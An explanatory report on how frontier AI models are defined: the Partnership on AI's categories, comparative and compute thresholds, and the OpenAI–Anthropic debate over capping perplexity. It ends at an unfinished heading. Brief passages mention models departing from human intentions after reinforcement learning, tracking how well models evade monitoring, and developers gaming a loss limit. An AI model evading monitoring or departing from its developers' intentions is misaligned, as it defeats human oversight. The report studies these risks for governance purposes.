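# Defining Frontier AI Models and Guidance for Deploying Foundation Models Safely

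## What a frontier model is and why anyone defines it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most advanced level of its time. The term spread in 2023, as AI companies and governments came to think that the most capable models carry risks that weaker ones do not, such as helping with biological weapons and attacks on computer networks. People who hold this view want developers of these models to take more precautions before and after release than developers of, for example, a music generator. They disagree on which models count as frontier models. Some define them by a description, others by comparison with rival models, tests for dangerous abilities or the amount of computation used in training, so a model can meet one definition but not another.

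### The basic terms

Every frontier model is a foundation model, which is the older term. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University introduced it in August 2021, in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, for a model that learns from broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. A bank that wanted software to translate letters, sort complaints and summarize reports once needed a separate model for each task. It can now adapt one large model to all three with written instructions or some extra training. The Stanford group chose the word "foundation" because such a model is central but unfinished. Other people build on it, and whatever they build inherits its flaws.

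The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies together with campaign groups and universities, uses the term in much the same sense. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* covers the models and the chat interfaces their makers put around them, but not the applications that other companies build on top. The Partnership calls an organization that trains such a model a model provider, to distinguish it from those that rent out computers, supply data or build applications, though one company may do several of these things. European Union law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for roughly the same thing as a foundation model.

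A trained model consists mostly of numbers called model weights, often hundreds of billions of them. During training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the weights hold everything the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model without the provider's consent, which is why so many rules on release and security concern them.

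Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For many language models, it is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) processed in training. For each token, the model performs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and correcting the weights takes about four more. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount above which a rule applies. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP, a little above this example.

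Compute measures the work that went into a model, but developers have to test the model to learn what it can do. One kind of test is red teaming, in which people or programs try to break the model's safeguards or make it cause harm. The Partnership on AI recommends red teaming before release to find out, for instance, whether somebody could later remove a model's safety features with additional training. Some developers also set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at a dangerous task at which they must add safeguards or hold the model back. They publish these thresholds in a document called a safety framework. Much of this vocabulary is recent. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published its first issue brief, on what red teaming is, in October 2023 and one on measuring training compute in May 2024, according to the list in its *Publications*.

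Providers release models in three main ways, which differ in who gets hold of the weights:

- In closed development, only the developer's own staff and a few outside testers use the model.
- In a restricted release, the public or paying customers reach the model through an interface that the provider controls. They never possess the weights, and the provider can monitor what they do and set limits.
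- In an open release, the provider publishes the weights for others to download.

The Partnership on AI adds a fourth category, the research release, for demonstrations and experiments that would need much more work before commercial use. A model may move between categories, so the Partnership advises providers to choose the one that fits the current stage and to revisit the guidance as their plans change. A provider can shut down an interface, but once it has published the weights, the Partnership notes, it has in effect no way to decommission the systems others build with them.

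### Why the frontier moves

"Foundation model" describes how people build and use a model, so the term still applies after more advanced models appear. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and the Stanford group gave as an example, is still a foundation model. It was also at the frontier in 2020, but it no longer is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* uses "frontier AI" to mean the most advanced general-purpose models at a given time, and the Forum expects that group to change as newer models appear.

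A definition has to allow for this movement by leaving room for judgement, comparing each model with others of its time, or revising a number periodically. A second difficulty is that a model does not become safer when a better one overtakes it. If it could help someone make a weapon at release, it can still do so three years later, when it is far behind the leaders and may be cheap to run. "Frontier" is therefore an imperfect stand-in for "dangerous." The best argument for using it anyway is that the newest models have abilities that nobody has yet had time to examine.

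### Three uses of a definition

A definition of frontier models can determine which companies may join an industry body, which advice applies to a model, or which developers have legal duties. How exact the definition needs to be depends on its purpose.

A definition used to decide membership needs the least precision, because admitting one firm too many does little harm. Under the criteria on the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must also have published guidelines for evaluating and reducing their risks, and have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release. These criteria are mostly about the company, and the Forum can check them by looking at the company's staff, computers and record. The Forum deliberately made its definition wider than the current state of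 the art so that more firms could contribute.

On the Partnership on AI's website, a provider selects a type of model and a type of release and receives a matching list of guidelines. Providers classify their own models, and the Partnership tells them to choose the higher-capability category when in doubt. A provider that chooses the wrong category gets advice that is too strict or too lax, but the Partnership imposes no penalty.

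A law that imposes duties on developers of frontier models needs a precise definition of the term, because a fine may depend on whether a model meets it. A developer must be able to tell in advance whether the law applies to its model, and a regulator must be able to prove that it does.

Suppose a start-up trains a model that beats every rival at programming but trails several of them in biology and mathematics. The phrase "state of the art" doesn't specify which of these subjects counts. An industry body can admit the firm anyway, since the firm plainly has the skill to take part. But if a statute used the phrase, the firm's lawyers would cite biology and mathematics to argue that the model isn't covered, and the regulator would cite programming to argue that it is. Whether the model qualifies could also change a month later, if a competitor releases one that is better at programming.

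### Who writes the definitions

The Partnership on AI's partners include Apple, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union, the BBC and the Oxford Internet Institute. Six technology companies gave it multi-year grants at the start, and its bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. Companies now supply 53% of its revenue and philanthropy 47%, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026).

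The Partnership has two protections against pressure from its funders. It accepts its main corporate funding only as general support, which donors cannot tie to a particular program, and its directors do not decide the content of individual projects. Companies still had a large part in drafting the deployment guidance, which the Partnership on AI (2023) published for comment on October 24, 2023, a week before the first international summit on AI safety, in the United Kingdom. More than 40 institutions contributed to the guidance. The Partnership lists 15 working group members, eight of them from technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It cautions against reading the text as the view of any one contributor.

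The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, bringing its membership to six. The members fund it through fees, promise at least three years of financial support and fill every seat on its board. Its revenue is small for a body with such wealthy members. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $3 million for the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before.

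Three of the six want a body with more authority. OpenAI said on September 15, 2026, that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards organization, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It is modeled on the self-regulatory organization that oversees brokers in the United States, which can fine and expel its members. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports, citing people familiar with the plan, that the companies hope to launch the body by early 2027 without government oversight. If it gains similar powers, it will need a stricter definition of membership, because that definition will determine which companies can be penalized.

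Sixteen individual companies signed the Seoul commitments, a set of voluntary promises about severe risks, in May 2024 at a summit that the British and South Korean governments hosted. More companies had joined by February 2025, when the British government last updated its page on the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The first sixteen included all six members of the Forum and developers from other regions, such as Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China. The signatories set up no common staff or budget, so each pays for its own compliance.

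Thirteen independent experts drafted the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that over 1,000 stakeholders contributed. The Partnership on AI says in *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* that it was one of them. The Commission's AI Office, which is funded by the EU budget, appointed the experts to lead four working groups. It also organized a general consultation, and the Commission mentions a separate workshop for model providers.

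Two US states enacted laws in 2025 that place duties on the developers of the largest models. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York enacted the RAISE Act.

The same few companies appear repeatedly in this list. All six members of the Forum signed at Seoul. Five of them are partners of the Partnership on AI, and the sixth, Anthropic, had an employee in the working group. Agreement among the voluntary texts is therefore weaker evidence of an independent consensus than their number suggests.

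Their definitions, and those in the laws, are of four kinds:

| Kind of definition | What decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative | Judgement against a description | Partnership on AI: cutting-edge general-purpose models that significantly advance on the state of the art |
| Comparative | Performance against other models | Frontier Model Forum: a general-purpose model that outperforms all those in wide use for at least 12 months |
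| Dangerous capability | Ability at a harmful task | Frontier Model Forum: a level of biological capability at which a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards |
| Compute | Arithmetic operations in training | California's 2025 act: a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations |

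## The Partnership on AI's qualitative definition

The Partnership on AI reserves its top category, "paradigm-shifting or frontier", for cutting-edge general-purpose models whose abilities go well beyond the current state of the art across several kinds of data, such as text, images and sound. It offers four considerations to help providers judge whether a model qualifies. Providers can apply them without a benchmark score or an exact compute figure, but two careful people can disagree about the same model. Such disagreement has become more likely with the spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer instead of only producing text or images.

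### How the Partnership wrote the guidance

The project grew out of meetings of the Partnership's steering committee on safety-critical AI in 2022. It formally began in April 2023 with a workshop that IBM co-hosted, and a working group met through the summer. Madhulika Srikumar, the Partnership's lead for AI safety, ran the project. The working group had eight employees of technology companies, two of the Partnership's staff, and five people from research and policy organizations, such as the Alan Turing Institute and the Center for Governance of AI. Jerremy Holland, the group's member from Apple, also chaired the Partnership's board.

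When it released the draft in October 2023, the Partnership on AI said that the AI community had lacked consensus on how to categorize models and releases. It took comments until January 15, 2024, and expected to publish an update that spring. Commenters asked for more guidance on openly released models and on the companies that adapt, host and build on them. In April 2024, the Partnership and the code-hosting company GitHub gathered 50 experts to discuss both subjects, according to the Partnership's *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models*. In July, the Partnership published the expanded guidance in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which covered the duties of those companies and did not change the three types of model.

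In early 2024, the Partnership on AI (2024) still quoted the four considerations in their original form in comments to a US government agency. That November, it published separate checklists for frontier models in restricted release, frontier models in closed development and less advanced models in open release. The two frontier checklists, in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), contain a reworded version of the considerations.

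### How a provider classifies a model

A provider that uses the website makes three choices, beginning with the type of model:

| Model type | What it covers | Examples on the website |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized narrow purpose | Models for a tightly limited task, with less potential for harm | Music generators |
| Advanced narrow and general purpose | Models that generate text, images, audio or video, and narrow models in high-consequence fields such as biology | GPT-4, Claude, ChatGPT, Llama, GitHub Copilot |
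| Paradigm-shifting or frontier | General-purpose models well beyond the state of the art | "Extremely large multimodal models" |

The Partnership on AI lists questions for each type and asks whether any of them apply, so one model can match more than one type. For example, a model that designs proteins has a narrow, well-defined task, which points to the specialized type, but it might also help someone prepare a biological attack, which points to the advanced type. The Partnership assigns the higher type to a model that does not fit into one category, so the protein model is an advanced model.

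A narrow model is unlikely to be classed above the middle type. The description of the frontier type covers only general-purpose models, so a narrow model that was better than any other at designing toxins would still belong in the middle. The four frontier considerations don't mention dangerous abilities either. The Partnership asks about chemical, biological and cyber attacks only under the middle type.

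The Partnership on AI set its top type above the leading models of the day, so GPT-4 and Claude fall in the middle type even though they were among the best models available in October 2023. In 2023 the Partnership described its guidance as covering models "from existing to frontier", as if the two did not overlap. In July 2024 it explained that current state-of-the-art models can generate text, images, audio and video, and may have a narrow or a general purpose, which is almost exactly its description of the middle type. On this reading, a model is at the frontier only while it is well ahead of the others, and it presumably drops back to the middle type when they catch up.

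The provider then chooses one of the four release types: open, restricted, closed or research. The Partnership has used "closed" in two senses. On its website, a closed model is one that only staff and a few outside testers can use. In *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, from November 2024, it is one that a company builds into its products without releasing it separately, as many companies do with the systems that recommend videos or posts. Millions of people could use a model that is closed in this second sense. The checklist for closed development doesn't clear this up, because it contains the description of restricted access, apparently by mistake.

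The last choice is whether the release is a major update to an existing model. An update is major if it drastically extends the model's abilities, poses new risks or meaningfully widens its uses, including harmful ones. The Partnership on AI gives the examples of adding video to a text-only model and connecting a model to live databases. It encourages providers making such an update to go through the guidance again. Letting a chatbot operate a computer would almost certainly be a major update, and it might also move the model up a type.

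These choices determine how much the Partnership asks of the provider. All 22 of its guidelines apply to a frontier model in restricted release, and its lists for less capable models are shorter.

### The four considerations

The Partnership phrased the considerations as questions in 2023 and as statements in 2024. In substance they are:

| Subject | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Are the model's abilities significantly more advanced than the state of the art? | Its abilities significantly advance the state of the art |
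| Scale | Does it use far more parameters (weights) or computing power than is now standard, in a breakthrough for large-scale training? | It shows a breakthrough in scale, in parameters or computing power, beyond current standards |
| Self-learning | Is there evidence that it can teach itself better than current AI can? | It can teach itself better than current AI systems can |
| Action | Does the provider let it carry out commands or act directly in the real world, through released interfaces or applications? | It makes direct action in the real world, or "agentic AI", possible through released interfaces or applications |

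Only the fourth question changed much. In 2023 it concerned what the provider allows. The 2024 version is a statement about what the model makes possible, and it adds the term "agentic AI". Both versions require released interfaces or applications. Read literally, this requirement excludes an agent that a developer uses only on its own premises, although the Partnership on AI includes the same statement in its checklist for closed development.

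Neither version requires a model to meet all four considerations. On the website, one is enough, because the question is whether any apply. In the checklists, the Partnership on AI writes that a model "could be considered" frontier if it meets "at least some" of the criteria. "Some" might mean one or several, and "could" leaves a provider free to decide that a model meeting some of them is not a frontier model.

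### A worked example: a cheap agent

Suppose that in 2026 a company makes a restricted release of a small, cheap model that operates a computer by reading the screen, moving the pointer and typing. Customers use it to fill in forms, book travel and pay invoices. Several rival models do the same work more reliably.

The model fails the consideration on capability because its rivals are better. It also fails the one on scale, because the company trained it with far less computing power than the leading developers use. Whether it meets the one on self-learning depends on what the term covers. If the model keeps notes on earlier jobs and consults them later, somebody could call that learning. But suppose its rivals do the same, so that it does not go beyond current AI in this respect. The model clearly meets the consideration on action, because paying an invoice is an act in the real world and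 the company has released the interface for doing so.

One reader goes to the website, finds that one consideration applies and classifies the model as frontier, which means the company should follow all 22 guidelines. A second reader starts from the description of the type and points out that a second-rate model does not advance the state of the art. This reader treats the considerations as aids to applying the description and puts the model in the middle type, with the chatbots and image generators. The rule about choosing the higher type doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it applies to models that do not fit into one category, and the second reader thinks that this one does.

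The first reader has the better case under the 2023 wording, since the word "any" is hard to argue against. Under the 2024 wording, the two sides are about equally strong. The Partnership now names agentic AI explicitly, but it also asks for "at least some" of the criteria, and this model meets one.

Neither classification reveals much about the model's risk, which depends on the job. The Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published in September 2025, gives a finer method for deciding how closely to monitor an agent. The decision depends on how serious a failure would be, whether anyone could undo it, and how much freedom the agent's design allows, for example through memory or a free choice of tools. Scheduling a meeting is low-stakes, while a payment is irreversible and an agent that can reach financial data is high-stakes. The same cheap model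 would therefore need closer monitoring when it pays invoices than when it arranges meetings, although the two jobs are alike under the consideration on action.

### What a description does well

The Partnership's definition contains no number that could go out of date. Its consideration on scale mentions computing power but compares a model with current standards, which rise as the industry grows. The Partnership said in 2023 that it wanted to avoid equating risk with size or generality alone. In its 2024 comments to the US agency, it noted that researchers disagreed about how well a compute-based definition tracked frontier models' abilities. In July 2025 it called the EU's compute threshold a widely acknowledged "imprecise proxy for risk". Yet in the same piece it asked the EU to bring that threshold as close as possible to those in other frameworks. A qualitative definition like the Partnership's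 is hard to align in this way.

A description can also take account of what a provider lets a model do. Two products can use the same model, with identical weights and training compute, but one answers questions in a chat window while the other can use a customer's email and bank account. Only the consideration on action separates them. The Partnership on AI's *Agents of Change* (2025) uses restaurant bookings to illustrate why this difference matters to the customer. An ordinary chatbot that fails gives the customer a list with the wrong restaurants or dates, while an agent that fails may book the wrong restaurant or even disclose sensitive personal information.

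The Partnership on AI argues mostly for the value of having several categories. In November 2024, when independent experts were drafting the EU's Code of Practice, it urged them to tailor their guidance to the type of model and the type of release. It argued that not every foundation model warrants the same oversight, because a model's abilities and the way a provider releases it both affect how much harm it can do. For example, a research release that demonstrates a new technique doesn't need the safeguards of a product that could affect millions of people. The Partnership also advised the drafters to expect revisions and to cover companies other than the model's provider.

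This is a convincing case against treating all models alike but a less convincing defense of the Partnership's particular categories, because providers benefit from tailored advice only if they can tell which advice is meant for them.

### Where the definition fails

The phrase "state of the art" doesn't specify which abilities count or which date to use for the comparison. A provider could compare its model with those available when training began or with those available on the day of release. Some of the guidelines apply before development starts, when the provider can only forecast what the model will be able to do. A company might begin work on a model that it expects to be far ahead of its rivals, and find at release that they have caught up. It would then have followed the frontier guidelines during development for a model that is no longer a frontier model. It is worse if a model turns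 out far better than its developer expected, because the developer will not have taken the early precautions. The Partnership on AI warns that the abilities of frontier models can emerge unexpectedly.

A provider that classifies its own model also has a reason to choose a lower type, because the Partnership on AI asks less of the providers of less risky models, which it presents as an advantage of its approach. Some companies may instead be tempted to choose a higher type, since "paradigm-shifting" is good advertising. The Partnership has no procedure for checking the choice. An outsider who disagrees can argue from the description, but can't point to a figure that the provider got wrong.

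The most serious problem is that agents are now ordinary products. When the Partnership on AI wrote the considerations in 2023, the ability to act in the real world could be taken as a sign that a model was unusually advanced. By November 2024 this was already doubtful. In its checklists, the Partnership lists agentic AI as a mark of the frontier, but also remarks that companies are increasingly building foundation models in general into operating systems and services as assistants or "agents". In a later article for Tech Policy Press, Srikumar and a co-author describe agents that already carry out transactions and handle sensitive data.

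If meeting one consideration is enough to make a model frontier, every model that a provider offers as an agent qualifies, even if it is far less capable than the leading models. The frontier type would then no longer single out the most advanced models, and providers of modest agents would face the longest list of guidelines. If a model must meet more than one consideration, an agent that can empty a bank account may get the same advice as an image generator. The Partnership could avoid both problems by removing action from the considerations and assessing it separately, using the questions about stakes and reversibility that it already applies to agents.

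The Partnership on AI does not appear to have made this change or any other to the categories in 2025 or 2026, although it promised in 2023 to keep them up to date. Its list of publications for this project ends on November 26, 2024. Its annual report for 2025 lists new work on subjects from synthetic media to corporate disclosure, but no revised deployment guidance. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which examines what providers publish about the effects of their models, still takes the "2023 Guidance" as its starting point.

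The website also keeps the 2023 questions, and its examples still include Google's chatbot Bard, since renamed Gemini. Both wordings are therefore still in use. The website classifies a model as frontier if just one consideration applies, but a provider that downloads a checklist has to decide what "at least some" means.

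## Definitions by comparison with existing models

The Partnership on AI treats comparison with the state of the art as one of four considerations. Other bodies define frontier models almost entirely by this comparison. To apply such a definition, a company needs to know which existing models count, as of what date and by what measure, and whether a new model must beat them or only match them. The early texts left most of these points unspecified.

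### From the White House to Seoul

Seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave the White House a set of voluntary commitments on July 21, 2023. The commitments about particular models, such as red teaming before release, applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gave the example of models more powerful than any yet released, and listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 among those already released. These commitments therefore did not cover any model already on the market.

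"Current" could mean July 2023 or the day a company releases its next model. On the first reading, the threshold stays at GPT-4's level permanently, and many ordinary chatbots exceed it by 2026. On the second, the threshold rises with every release, and a company has made no promises about a new model that falls just short of a rival's. Like "state of the art", "overall" doesn't specify which abilities count.

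Five days later, *Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launch Frontier Model Forum* used a similar test. The press release defined frontier models as large-scale machine-learning models that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. The Forum was set up for developers of frontier models, but its definition, taken literally, excluded every existing model, because no model can exceed itself.

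The British government set a lower threshold for its summit at Bletchley Park that November. The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union endorsed there defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", which includes the leading models themselves. It also covers narrow systems with harmful abilities at that level, so a specialized model for designing toxins might have qualified as a frontier model, though the Partnership would put it in its middle type.

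The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 kept "match or exceed" but left out narrow systems and the word "today's". That word had tied the comparison to the models of autumn 2023, so without it the Seoul definition changes as the most advanced models do. The EU's AI Act uses nearly the same wording to define "high-impact capabilities" but adds a compute threshold.

None of these texts specifies how close a model must come to another to match it. This matters because measurements of ability are imprecise. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of 154, with an error range of about 151.5 to 158.4. It is unclear whether a rival with a score of 152 matches it.

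### The Frontier Model Forum's twelve-month test

The Frontier Model Forum later replaced its launch definition with a more workable one. For membership purposes, the Forum now counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model if it outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison can use either a range of conventional benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. The Forum had adopted this wording by September 2024 and has not changed it since.

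Let B(t) be the best score of any model widely deployed by date t. A new model is a frontier model on date t if it scores higher than B(t − 12 months), even if it scores far below the best newer models.

Conventional benchmarks are sets of questions or tasks with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and programming. High-risk assessments test for abilities that could help someone do serious harm. For example, the Frontier Model Forum describes a test in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model and some without, and testers measure how much the model improves their success. Because the definition uses "or", a model can qualify on either kind of test. A general-purpose model with mediocre benchmark scores but unusually strong biology capabilities would therefore count, though it might not under the White House wording.

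The one-year lookback lets more firms qualify, as the Forum intended. If a frontier model had to exceed every other model, only one company at a time could have one, but the Forum has six members. The leading developers overtake one another every few months, so under the launch wording a firm might have qualified in March, dropped out in May and qualified again in September. The lookback makes such changes less likely. The Forum also dropped "large-scale", so a small model can now qualify if it performs well enough.

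A model raises the threshold for counting as frontier only after a year in "wide" deployment, and the Forum doesn't define "wide". Anthropic gave its Mythos model a restricted release in April 2026. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems by itself. If a restricted release isn't wide deployment, the twelve months never begin, and a model can alarm a government without raising the threshold for other models. The same is true of a model that its developer uses only in-house.

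### Three models under the twelve-month test

Suppose there are only three general-purpose models in the world, with these scores out of 100:

| Model | Wide release | Programming | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | March 2025 | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Birch | January 2026 | 86 | 84 | 85 |
| Cedar | June 2026 | 74 | 66 | 70 |

Cedar is a cheap model from a small firm. When it is released, Alder has been out for 15 months and Birch for five, so Cedar has to beat only Alder, the one model that has been out for at least a year. Cedar's average score is higher than Alder's, which makes it a frontier model even though it trails Birch by 15 points. Birch is also a frontier model. Oddly, Alder qualifies too, although it is the oldest and weakest of the three, because no other model has been out for a year. Under the Seoul wording, only Birch would count.

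In January 2027, Birch will have been out for a year, and the bar will rise from 65 to 85. Alder and Cedar will both fall below it. Birch will stay above it until a better model has been out for a year, because the definition compares Birch only with other models.

These results depend on using the average. Cedar would have failed on its first day if only science counted, since it scored 66 points to Alder's 70, or if a model had to win on every benchmark. It would have passed if only programming counted. "A range of" benchmarks implies more than one but doesn't specify how to combine them, so a company that wants to join the Forum can present the combination that suits it.

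A large advantage of the delay is that everyone has known since January 2026 what the threshold will be in January 2027, provided they agree on the benchmarks. A firm that begins work on a model in spring 2026 can look up the score that will make it a frontier model that December. Under a "state of the art" definition, it would have to guess what its rivals are about to release.

### What falling costs do to the line

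Cedar is plausible because a given level of ability quickly becomes cheap. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, matching last year's best model would on average cost about a thirteenth of what it cost then, and a developer needs to do only slightly better than that model to meet the Forum's test. Epoch AI also notes, in describing its index, that better software lets developers train models to the same capability with less compute.

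Some costs have fallen much faster than the average. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the cost would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months.

A threshold defined by comparison with existing models rises as abilities become cheaper, so it doesn't cover a growing number of old models as a fixed threshold does. This helps an industry body keep its membership current. It is awkward for a regulator worried about a particular ability, because the rule stops applying to a model at about the time many more people can afford to run one like it.

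Faster progress has also made the Forum's test more lenient in one sense, though its wording hasn't changed. Epoch AI found that from April 2024 the best score on its index rose about 90% faster than before, so a model a year behind the leader can now trail it by nearly twice as much and still pass.

### The search for a common yardstick

Comparing models requires a measure, and benchmarks become less useful as scores approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that companies long used to rank their models, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. A new model therefore has almost no room to outscore a year-old one, even if it is much better.

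OpenAI wants to use perplexity, a measure with more headroom. On November 22, 2026, its chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and suggested perplexity as the measure.

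Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the correct next three words of a passage. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, and its cube root, a kind of average, is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of that average, 4, so the model's uncertainty was on average equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that assigned each correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

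Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss. It is 1.39 for the first model in the example and 0.69 for the second. OpenAI's figures are also logarithms, although some news reports present them as plain perplexities. They are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68.

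Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that under Pachocki's plan, developers would promise not to exceed a common limit until they understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them. They would also agree on ways to test models and to check one another's safety claims. Models would then be measured against a fixed limit instead of against rival models. The limit would not change when a competitor made progress, and a developer that reached it later and at lower cost would still have to stop there.

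#### The case for perplexity

Pachocki mainly argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. If he is right, perplexity measures progress in the process that produces this intelligence. The record gives him some support. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) opposes relying on any one number but grants that perplexity has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and that improvements in it have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

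Perplexity also reflects gains in efficiency, which a count of arithmetic operations misses. An employee of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made this point in a personal comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). If a company finds a way to train an equally good predictor with a tenth of the compute, a compute threshold no longer covers the model, but a limit on perplexity does. Developers can also measure perplexity before the later stages of training, so they would know they were near a limit well before they had a product to sell.

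Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where their proposal's first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It is also unclear how to use perplexity to set a limit "relative to people", because no point on the scale marks human ability, and OpenAI learned what a model at 0.76 could do by building one.

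#### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the essay, published Anthropic's own loss curve in return and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

First, a limit on loss ignores the second of two stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers train a model to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and a program rewards good results. Loss depends only on pretraining. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to a Chinese account of the reply, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).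 A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could cheat at almost no cost. It could adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the finished model is just as strong, perhaps by saving some of its best training data for the second stage. Testing every model on the same texts would not prevent this, because the manipulation would happen in training, not in measurement. Even without cheating, Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that scores from different families of models are comparable, because models split text into tokens differently and learn from different data. That is a serious problem for a measure meant to compare developers.

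Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

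#### How much a limit on loss would achieve

OpenAI's own curve supports the first objection for the years before 2026. Mowshowitz reads it as showing little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a limit set just beyond GPT-4 might have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved in between. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* attributes the dramatic reasoning gains of o1, o3 and GPT-5 to reinforcement learning rather than bigger pretraining runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) had already warned that regulation would become more diffuse and complex once developers reached the limits of pretraining alone.

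In 2026 the curve began to fall steeply again, starting with GPT-5.3, which makes a limit on loss more useful than it would have been in 2024. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much such a limit could slow progress by measuring how fast open-weight reasoning models' scores on Epoch's index rose when the perplexity of the underlying model stayed the same. They rose 52% as fast as the best scores among open models (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). If the result carries over to the leading closed models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The real effect might be smaller, because companies under a cap would work harder on everything else.

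The two companies' positions are closer than they appear in the exchange. Pachocki asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Kaplan wants other measurements alongside loss. They disagree mainly about how much to rely on loss. Kaplan's objections rule out a limit based on loss alone, because the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 shows that loss can rank models in the wrong order. His objections are weaker against using loss as an early warning that a nearly finished model needs closer testing.

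## Definitions by dangerous capability

Some definitions classify a model as frontier by the harm somebody could do with it, because its rank among other models and its skill at predicting text reveal little about that harm. For example, a model might qualify because it could help a novice make a biological weapon, even if many other models score higher on every benchmark. Under such a definition, an old model still counts as a frontier model after newer ones overtake it.

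### Models that could be dangerous

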